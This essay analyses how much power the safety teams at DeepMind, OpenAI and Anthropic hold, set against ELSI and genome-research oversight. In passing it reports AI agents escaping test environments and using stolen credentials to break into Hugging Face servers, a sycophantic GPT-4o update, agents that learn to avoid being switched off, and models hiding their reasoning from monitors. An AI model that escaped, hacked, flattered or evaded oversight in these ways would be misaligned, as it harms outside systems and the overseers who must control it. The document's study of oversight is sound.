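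Close involvement produced better results in the HapMap Project, which began in the early 2000s and studied genetic differences among populations. ELSI researchers helped decide which populations to include and how to describe them, and insisted that the project consult each community before collecting samples. Boyer and McEwen say that this slowed the project and frustrated some of its scientists. The social scientists had no formal veto there either, but the communities could refuse to give samples, and an earlier project on human genetic diversity had been accused of exploitation. So the HapMap scientists needed the social scientists' help in a way that most of SynBERC's biologists did not.

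### Writing a human genome

In June 2025 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, announced £10 million for the Synthetic Human Genome project. The project's scientists, led by the chemist Jason Chin, want to develop ways to build long stretches of human DNA from scratch. They hope to make a complete human chromosome, around 2 percent of the genome, within about five years. The technique might lead to cells that resist viruses, but critics worry that somebody could one day use it to design people.

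The project has included a social research program, Care-full Synthesis, from the beginning. The sociologist Joy Zhang of the University of Kent leads it and plans to study how people in different parts of the world view the research and what they think would make it responsible. The program started early relative to both the project's founding and its research work.

Wellcome's £10 million is for the whole project, and that total doesn't show how well the social program could defend its share. ELSI's 5 percent supports a whole academic field because it comes from a large program, but the same percentage may be almost useless in a small one. In Wellcome's project it would be £500,000, or £100,000 a year for five years. That might pay for one or two researchers, too few to conduct serious interviews on several continents and also follow the work of five laboratories.

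The program's announced task is to study and consult, not to approve experiments. If Zhang's team found strong opposition to a particular use, the scientists and Wellcome would decide what to do about it. The firm limits come from British law, which requires a risk assessment before laboratories create genetically modified organisms and prohibits placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman. These rules also apply to private companies that employ no social scientists.

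## Did early concern for safety give the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI lasting power?

Private AI laboratories had no funder like NIH that could attach safety rules to its money, and for most of their history no law covered the models they trained. Their safety staff therefore had only the power that founders, managers and owners gave them. DeepMind (London, 2010) and OpenAI (San Francisco, December 2015) are useful cases because their founders warned from the beginning that advanced AI could be dangerous, but both laboratories built most of their safety bodies later.

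### DeepMind's first six years

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early, partly to press the company on safety. But DeepMind had no safety function, because nobody there had the job of checking its research.

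DeepMind's founders tried to secure safety commitments when they sold the company. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, the agreement would give the board control over it.

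Few safety bodies have had a stronger power on paper, but a board that controls only AGI has nothing to decide until somebody declares that AGI exists. The agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know who would make that declaration. Similarly, under the Clinical Center's 1953 policy, a committee could review an investigator's procedure only after the investigator recognized that it was unusual.

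Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes how the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman both took part, and by the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor. The board apparently never met again. Its outside members had been independent of Google's managers but had their own interests in AI.

DeepMind's first technical safety team formed in about 2016, some six years after the company was founded. Its early work included *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University. The paper describes a robot that earns rewards for sorting boxes indoors and for fetching boxes from outside. If its owner switches it off whenever it goes out in the rain, it may learn to stay indoors, because interruptions reduce its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong worked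 out when a program can learn without being influenced by such interruptions, so that it has no reason to avoid them. This was useful research on future machines, but it gave the team no say over DeepMind's own projects.

### Seven years of negotiation

DeepMind also tried outside review in its health unit, which built an app to warn doctors of kidney injury. In 2016 it appointed a panel of independent reviewers who could examine the unit's work and publish their findings. The next year Britain's data regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In late 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health unit, and the panel ended, though the reviewers had not asked for either change and had no power to prevent them.

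Meanwhile the founders were trying to win back some control of the whole company. Olson's book and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, describe this effort. One plan would have turned DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to the public and a board that Google did not control. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, the founders told staff about plans to separate from Google. Google ended the talks in 2021.

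DeepMind's financial dependence on Google helps explain why Google could refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived a debt of £1.1 billion. It could threaten to leave, but it would have needed someone else to pay for its computers and several hundred researchers. The founders had the most bargaining power during the sale, when Google badly wanted them to sign. After that, they depended on Google to keep its promise.

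Some restraint did come from inside DeepMind. A review committee of its managers and researchers considered how to release AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the company consulted more than 30 outside experts on the release. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper about Sparrow, a chatbot meant to follow 23 rules, but did not offer the chatbot to the public. Sparrow still broke its rules in 8 percent of the conversations in which testers tried to make it do so.

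### Councils inside Google

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to compete with ChatGPT. That year the new Google DeepMind publicly described two internal bodies. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under Legg deals with extreme risks. In early 2024 the company put several teams into an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. Its leader, Anca Dragan, became responsible for the safety of current Gemini models and for research on later ones.

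These bodies are much closer to Google's products than the 2015 board was. They are also made up of Google employees, and the company has not published their minutes or any rule that would stop executives from overriding them.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro gives some idea of how much influence the two councils have. Google released the model in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later, although it had promised governments to report on the risks of its most advanced models. Google called the first version experimental. The safety tests may well have been complete before the release, but outsiders could not check that during those weeks, when people were already using the model. There is no well-documented case in which either council stopped a release against the wishes of research managers.

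DeepMind's safety staff had one advantage, continuity. Two of the founders still run the laboratory or its safety work, and Google has expanded the technical safety teams without breaking them up. This fits Boeker's finding that early choices last when the people who made them keep their influence.

### Safety researchers who built the models

In its first year, OpenAI hired people to work on safety. Dario Amodei joined in 2016 and led a safety team. Shortly before joining, he and several colleagues had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists ways learning programs could cause accidents. Paul Christiano joined soon after Amodei and worked on how to train a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do.

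In 2017 he, Amodei, Legg and researchers from both laboratories published a method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It works as follows:

1. A program tries out a task, such as moving a simulated body.
2. A person watches two short clips of its attempts and chooses the better one.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts such choices.
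4. The first program trains to earn higher scores, and the cycle repeats.

If clips A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives 73 percent. The simulated body learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

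The same method makes language models follow instructions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used a version of this training, so a technique that safety researchers had developed to convey human wishes to machines became essential to a very popular product.

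The safety researchers also helped make the models larger. Amodei became vice president of research and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues, showed that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, rises. With enough data and computing power, the error is proportional to N^(−0.076), so ten times as many parameters reduce it by about 16 percent. Companies could now estimate how much a larger model would improve before they paid to train it.

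The researchers argued that building capable language models would help safety, because methods of controlling such models can't be tested without them and the first laboratory to build them can set an example. But every competitor also learned from the results that larger models worked better.

For a few years, this combination seemed to give safety concerns real influence. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November. The nine-month delay was unusual at the time, and critics called it a publicity stunt.

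Many of the people responsible for OpenAI's early safety work then left. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Christiano left in January 2021 to start a nonprofit research group. They had held senior positions and done some of the company's most valuable work, but they decided they could do more elsewhere. In January 2021, OpenAI also hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI was by then in its sixth year and was partly rebuilding the safety function it had started in its first.

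### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, which Leike led with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power that the company had "secured to date".

OpenAI's promise was less generous than it looked beside NIH's set-aside for research on the effects of genome science. NIH's 5 percent applied to each year's budget and grew with it, whereas OpenAI's 20 percent was a share of the compute it had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute then, and used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The team's 20 units would be 1.3 percent of the 1,500 units used over the four years. The promise also set no schedule for providing the compute.

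The team seems to have received much less compute than it expected. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and that its total never came near 20 percent. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had at times struggled for compute. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this. The team lasted only ten months, though OpenAI could say that it would have delivered the rest of the compute later, since the team had been given four years.

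Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's short-lived removal of Sam Altman in November 2023, left the same week as Leike. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, according to Fortune (2024). Less than ten days later, the company announced a board safety committee.

More people followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI, and that by August only about 16 remained. He did not think they had coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". His figures are one former employee's estimate, and some of those who left may have had better offers. Still, losing nearly half a team in a few months is hard to explain by ordinary turnover.

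OpenAI's Superalignment team was a research group that had been promised a budget. It never had the power to stop dangerous releases, so OpenAI did not lose that power when the team ended. Other staff did most of the work of judging new models, including the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

### The dates on three clocks

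Both laboratories began research within about a year of opening, so the timing of their safety teams is almost the same whether measured from founding or from the start of research. The first harm is harder to date. For DeepMind, the first official finding of harm is the 2017 ruling on patient records, although the kidney app did not then use AI. OpenAI found out in April 2021 that players of a text game were using GPT-3 to write sexual stories about children.

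| Step | Founding and work clocks | Harm clock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: Google promises an ethics board (2014) | About 4 years after | 3 years before |
| DeepMind: first technical safety team (about 2016) | About 6 years after | 1 year before |
| Google DeepMind: two safety councils (by 2023) | About 13 years after | 6 years after |
| OpenAI: first safety researchers (2016) | Within a year | 5 years before |
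| OpenAI: Superalignment and Preparedness (2023) | Almost 8 years after | 2 years after |

If we instead date the start of harm from OpenAI to when its own test runs first did serious damage to others, it began in July 2026, and all of the company's safety teams were early. That month, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

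### The reorganization of 2026

By then, OpenAI had dissolved two more teams with related duties. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI had created the second team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven members moved to other teams in early 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left in July.

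In a larger change that same month, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a head of research twice in less than two years.

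Chen gave a practical reason for the merger in a memo that Zeff reported on for Wired. OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", and release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that ethics teams learn about projects only at the very end. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, haste reduces a superior's real authority, and the merger did nothing to slow the releases.

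In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Engadget that the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. He was at least the third person to hold that job since 2023.

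Constantin (2026), whose article *OpenAI preparedness team* includes OpenAI's denial, notes that nobody disputes that the work was divided among senior specialists. She worried that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. An overview would matter if, for example, a model was only moderately good at biology and at hacking but could use one to make up for its weakness in the other. The arrangement could work as well as a separate team if Jain has the time and authority to put the specialists' findings together, but it probably won't if she is mostly busy with the next launch.

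### What happened when safety staff were closer to research

Chen thinks such mergers help because safety staff who work inside research learn about problems sooner, while they can still change things. Critics fear that people who report to a head of research will find it harder to object, since that person is also responsible for getting models finished.

The Hugging Face attack supports Chen's view in one respect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. The company had protected those products better than its own test environment. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all training and test runs in which models used tools. A safety team that examines a model shortly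 before release cannot prevent an accident that happens earlier, during testing.

The response also went beyond changing titles. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks in Astra, a model it was developing. That term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a set of risk thresholds and safeguards first published in December 2023. To reach the critical level in cybersecurity, a model must, for example, be able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

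Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Axios had written on August 7, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI might be the first leading AI laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

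OpenAI also introduced a rule that gives safety staff something close to a power to stop work:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to stronger automated systems.
2. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams.
3. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

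By default, the run stops when nobody understands what is happening, just as research on people cannot proceed until an IRB approves it. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute the monitored models use to produce their output. This is separate from the 20 percent it promised Superalignment. The company is apparently providing the compute for monitoring because the work cannot continue without it.

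It is less clear that the merger deserves the credit. It was only a few weeks old, while the threshold that Astra approached had existed since 2023, when the Preparedness team was separate. The accident at Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI before its planned public share sale. At some point, 394 OpenAI employees also signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The rule covers an alarm during a run, not the decision to train or release a model. OpenAI has not said who can restart a run after a pause, or whether executives can overrule the safety staff.

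Earlier episodes do not show that either closeness to research or separation from it was enough. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. But the New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without the approval of a safety board that the two companies shared. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after squeezing some of its safety tests into about a week, according to the Washington Post. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. Superalignment had its own leaders, but it could not get the computers that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

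### What it costs to object

Besides Achiam and Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August after less than a year. People leave for many reasons, so departures are weak evidence about the merits of a reorganization. But frequent changes like these weaken a safety function even when each person leaves on good terms, because successors need time to learn whom they can trust and which test results look odd.

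Dismissals matter more to the argument about independence. In early 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan for an erotic mode in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI later postponed the mode indefinitely, so her side of the product dispute partly prevailed.

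In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies while the investigation went on. Wang had opened a message meant for an executive whose mailbox she could still see. She said she had reported this within minutes, and that the company's technicians had failed to remove her access when she asked.

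Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to protect its secrets, and even a conscientious researcher can break a rule. But research managers and executives made the decision, and the three researchers had no independent appeal and none of the protection against removal that the 1978 commission had wanted for IRB members. The three said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the merger could give safety staff more information but leave them less willing to use it.

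OpenAI did act on one of the letter's requests. In November it began placing assessors from four outside organizations, including METR, inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on the scope of their work, disputes, and when they may publish. The assessors do not depend on a research manager for promotion, but OpenAI still decides whom to let in, and the assessors cannot stop a release.

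On the scoring sheet for safety functions, OpenAI's safety teams lost a point or two for appointment and removal in 2026, because their leader now reports to research. They gained points for involvement and information, at least by the company's own description. A documented pause also counts as an effect on research, but it earns full marks only if the safety staff obtained it against research managers' wishes, and nobody has shown that they did.

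### When safety work sells

The safety researchers who developed learning from human feedback gained influence because OpenAI needed their method. This may suggest that safety teams should choose work that also improves products. Christiano defended his part in developing the method in a 2023 essay, arguing that companies would have adopted something similar anyway, and that simple methods had to work before researchers could tackle the harder problem of models that deceive the people who judge them.

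The method did make models more polite and less likely to help with obvious crimes. But whoever chooses the feedback decides what the method is used for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had given more weight to ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update, and it admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

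The technique was essentially the one from 2017, but its goal had changed from learning what people want to learning what makes them click approval. Only the testers' doubts still served safety, and they were given less weight than the ratings. So a method can become indispensable without giving more influence to its inventors or to others who worry about the same dangers. By 2025 several of the inventors were working for competitors.

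Monitoring is a harder test because its commercial benefit is smaller. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read this text for signs that a model plans to cheat or to break into something. The text becomes less useful if training teaches the model to hide its intentions, or if a new design lets it reason without words. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that the most advanced models were already becoming harder to monitor, and they urged OpenAI not to go ahead with changes that would make monitoring harder still.

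For now, OpenAI needs the monitoring to run Astra safely, so research managers have their own reason to protect it. That could change if a new design is cheaper and more capable but leaves no readable reasoning. A safety team would then have to ask the company to give up a better product in return for only a lower risk of an accident.

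## What does Anthropic show about founding a laboratory around safety?

Anthropic is the clearest example of a large AI laboratory founded for the sake of safety. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some add that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did not get along. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026.

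### How early was it?

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its first employees came from the community worried about AI risk. But it released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, before it had published rules for checking its own projects. It published those rules that September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions for training and releasing models and provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer to carry it out.

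These formal powers came more than two and a half years after Anthropic's founding and almost as long after it began to train models. They were early only relative to reported harm, since the best-known reports of criminals using Claude came afterwards.

Several founders had also led capability work at OpenAI before starting Anthropic. They believed that building advanced models carefully could make the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods, partly because they compete with it for staff. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why.

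Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. The founding aim can therefore justify either speeding up or slowing down, so it does not determine what the company should do when a model is ready before its safeguards are.

### From an assessment to a decision

The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centers on Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' dangers and safeguards and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The procedure is as follows:

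1. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model in use only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.
2. The company's own specialists assess the risks and write the report.
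3. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing models.
5. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of the board.
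6. The board and the trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

The officer's job includes approving decisions on development and release, so the role is more than advisory. But the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement in which the officer rejects a decision that the chief executive supports. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to ask how the company would resolve disagreements among its managers, board and trust.

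The officer also interprets the policy, which presumably includes judging whether marginal risk plays a "major role". If so, the officer, who is one of the two people making the decision, helps determine whether it needs the board's approval. Investigators at the Clinical Center had similar discretion under the 1953 policy.

Anthropic can release a model before the next Risk Report, and its staff may already be using a powerful internal model when the company publishes its analysis. The company also has other checks before a release. According to Sharma, Anthropic's share prospectus describes a team that examines every new model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, after which the company decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold the model.

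Parts of the policy make it harder to hide a bad decision. At least 200 of the more than 5,000 employees receive the unredacted report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one member of the board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot stop a model.

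### The promise to pause

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise.

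| | First version, September 2023 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Required for each level of capability | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Risk from other companies | Does not change the requirement | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and trust approve |

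Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still recommended the stricter measures to the industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

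A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose Anthropic's models create 1 unit of risk a year. If it pauses, a share *s* of their use moves to a rival whose models are *r* times as risky. The pause removes 1 unit and adds *s* × *r*, so it makes the world less safe if

s × r > 1.

A pause increases total risk if the rival is twice as risky and more than half of the use moves there, but it can't if the rival is equally risky.

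The calculation assumes that Anthropic's presence does not affect how fast its rivals work. Critics dispute this. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. If rivals hurry because Anthropic is close behind, they would also slow down if Anthropic paused. The size of this effect is a matter of judgment, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to judge it small.

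Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first version, Anthropic's policy has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

The two remaining duties to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies when all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it requires Anthropic to match their precautions. Neither duty covers a close race in which one rival is careless. This is a large gap, since Amodei says the leading American companies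 are rarely more than a few months apart.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Any company has that freedom, but the first version of Anthropic's policy had added an obligation to pause.

### A policy that moved

The February revision was the largest of several changes. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes came just before the old rules would have applied. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because people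 tricked the model into bypassing its safeguards than because an employee stole it.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

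Each change may have been reasonable. People who wrote safety levels in 2023 had to guess at future dangers, as in Collingridge's dilemma, and the company says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. But a limit offers less protection if the company can relax it when close to reaching it. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the trust cannot block a weaker version by itself.

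The policy did affect the company's work, however. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In 2024 the company admitted that it had broken some of its rules in the first year. For example, one set of tests was three days late, and some tests did not use basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the danger from these lapses minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

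The policy also influenced other companies. According to GovAI, Anthropic was the first to publish such a framework, 11 other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. Like the Clinical Center's committee, the policy may matter more as a model for others than as a limit on Anthropic itself.

### People and resources

Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If the second group is just over 100 people, it is about 2 percent of the staff.

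These numbers come from the company and describe a change, not the total number of people working on safety. They suggest that, despite the early start, fewer people worked on safety than the chief executive now wanted. As in the urn model with a hiring target, managers can correct an early balance, and they can also move the same people back.

The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that there are enough resources to implement it, but it does not reserve a share of money, staff or computing power. ELSI's share was only 5 percent, but the genome institute's director could not cut it in a bad year.

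Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. One was to build an internal method of testing its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would find ways around them at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. It ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

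### Models that waited

Anthropic's founders say the company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and held it back because they feared setting off a race. Anthropic made that decision before the policy existed. In April 2026 the company gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

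In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei described three further delays, which concern different stages of the work:

- Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models because the systems that detect misuse were not good enough.
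- It limited employees' use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei also promised a trial in which the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

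If Amodei's account is accurate, safety concerns influenced Anthropic's plans before the training started, much earlier than most ethics teams get involved. The delay was substantial for a company whose rivals are a few months behind or ahead, but it is hard to call it costly. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the delay did not test whether the company would accept a fall in its share price.

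The best outside evidence concerns how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

That estimate comes close to a threshold in the company's policy, which treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a sign that AI research is becoming automated. But METR compared one year with the year before on certain tasks, while the policy compares overall progress with what would happen without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress made so far without such help. METR's figure therefore does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic. The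 duties to delay would apply if Anthropic crossed the threshold and the conditions about competitors also held.

Other outside evidence doesn't show a clear advantage from starting early. In summer 2026, it emerged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped their test environments, and that some had broken into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). OpenAI, whose safety teams had repeatedly lost their leaders, came first in risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). That is only one category, and OpenAI did so partly because it ran a wider set of tests, which may not mean that it acts on the results.

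### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, in which a broad coalition calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

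The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they rarely agree about AI. Some want to stop the development of more powerful systems, others want it to go as fast as possible, and a few run their own AI companies. The coalition is so broad that a single rival or school of thought is unlikely to have been behind the criticism, but most signers had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's decisions.

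Critics who say Anthropic weakened its pledges are right about the promise to pause. The claim that it did so quietly is harder to defend, because the company published the new policy and its reasons. METR's findings support the claim that Anthropic is moving fast, but speed alone does not show that the company is reckless.

Some former employees shared the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Three former employees and two others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew.

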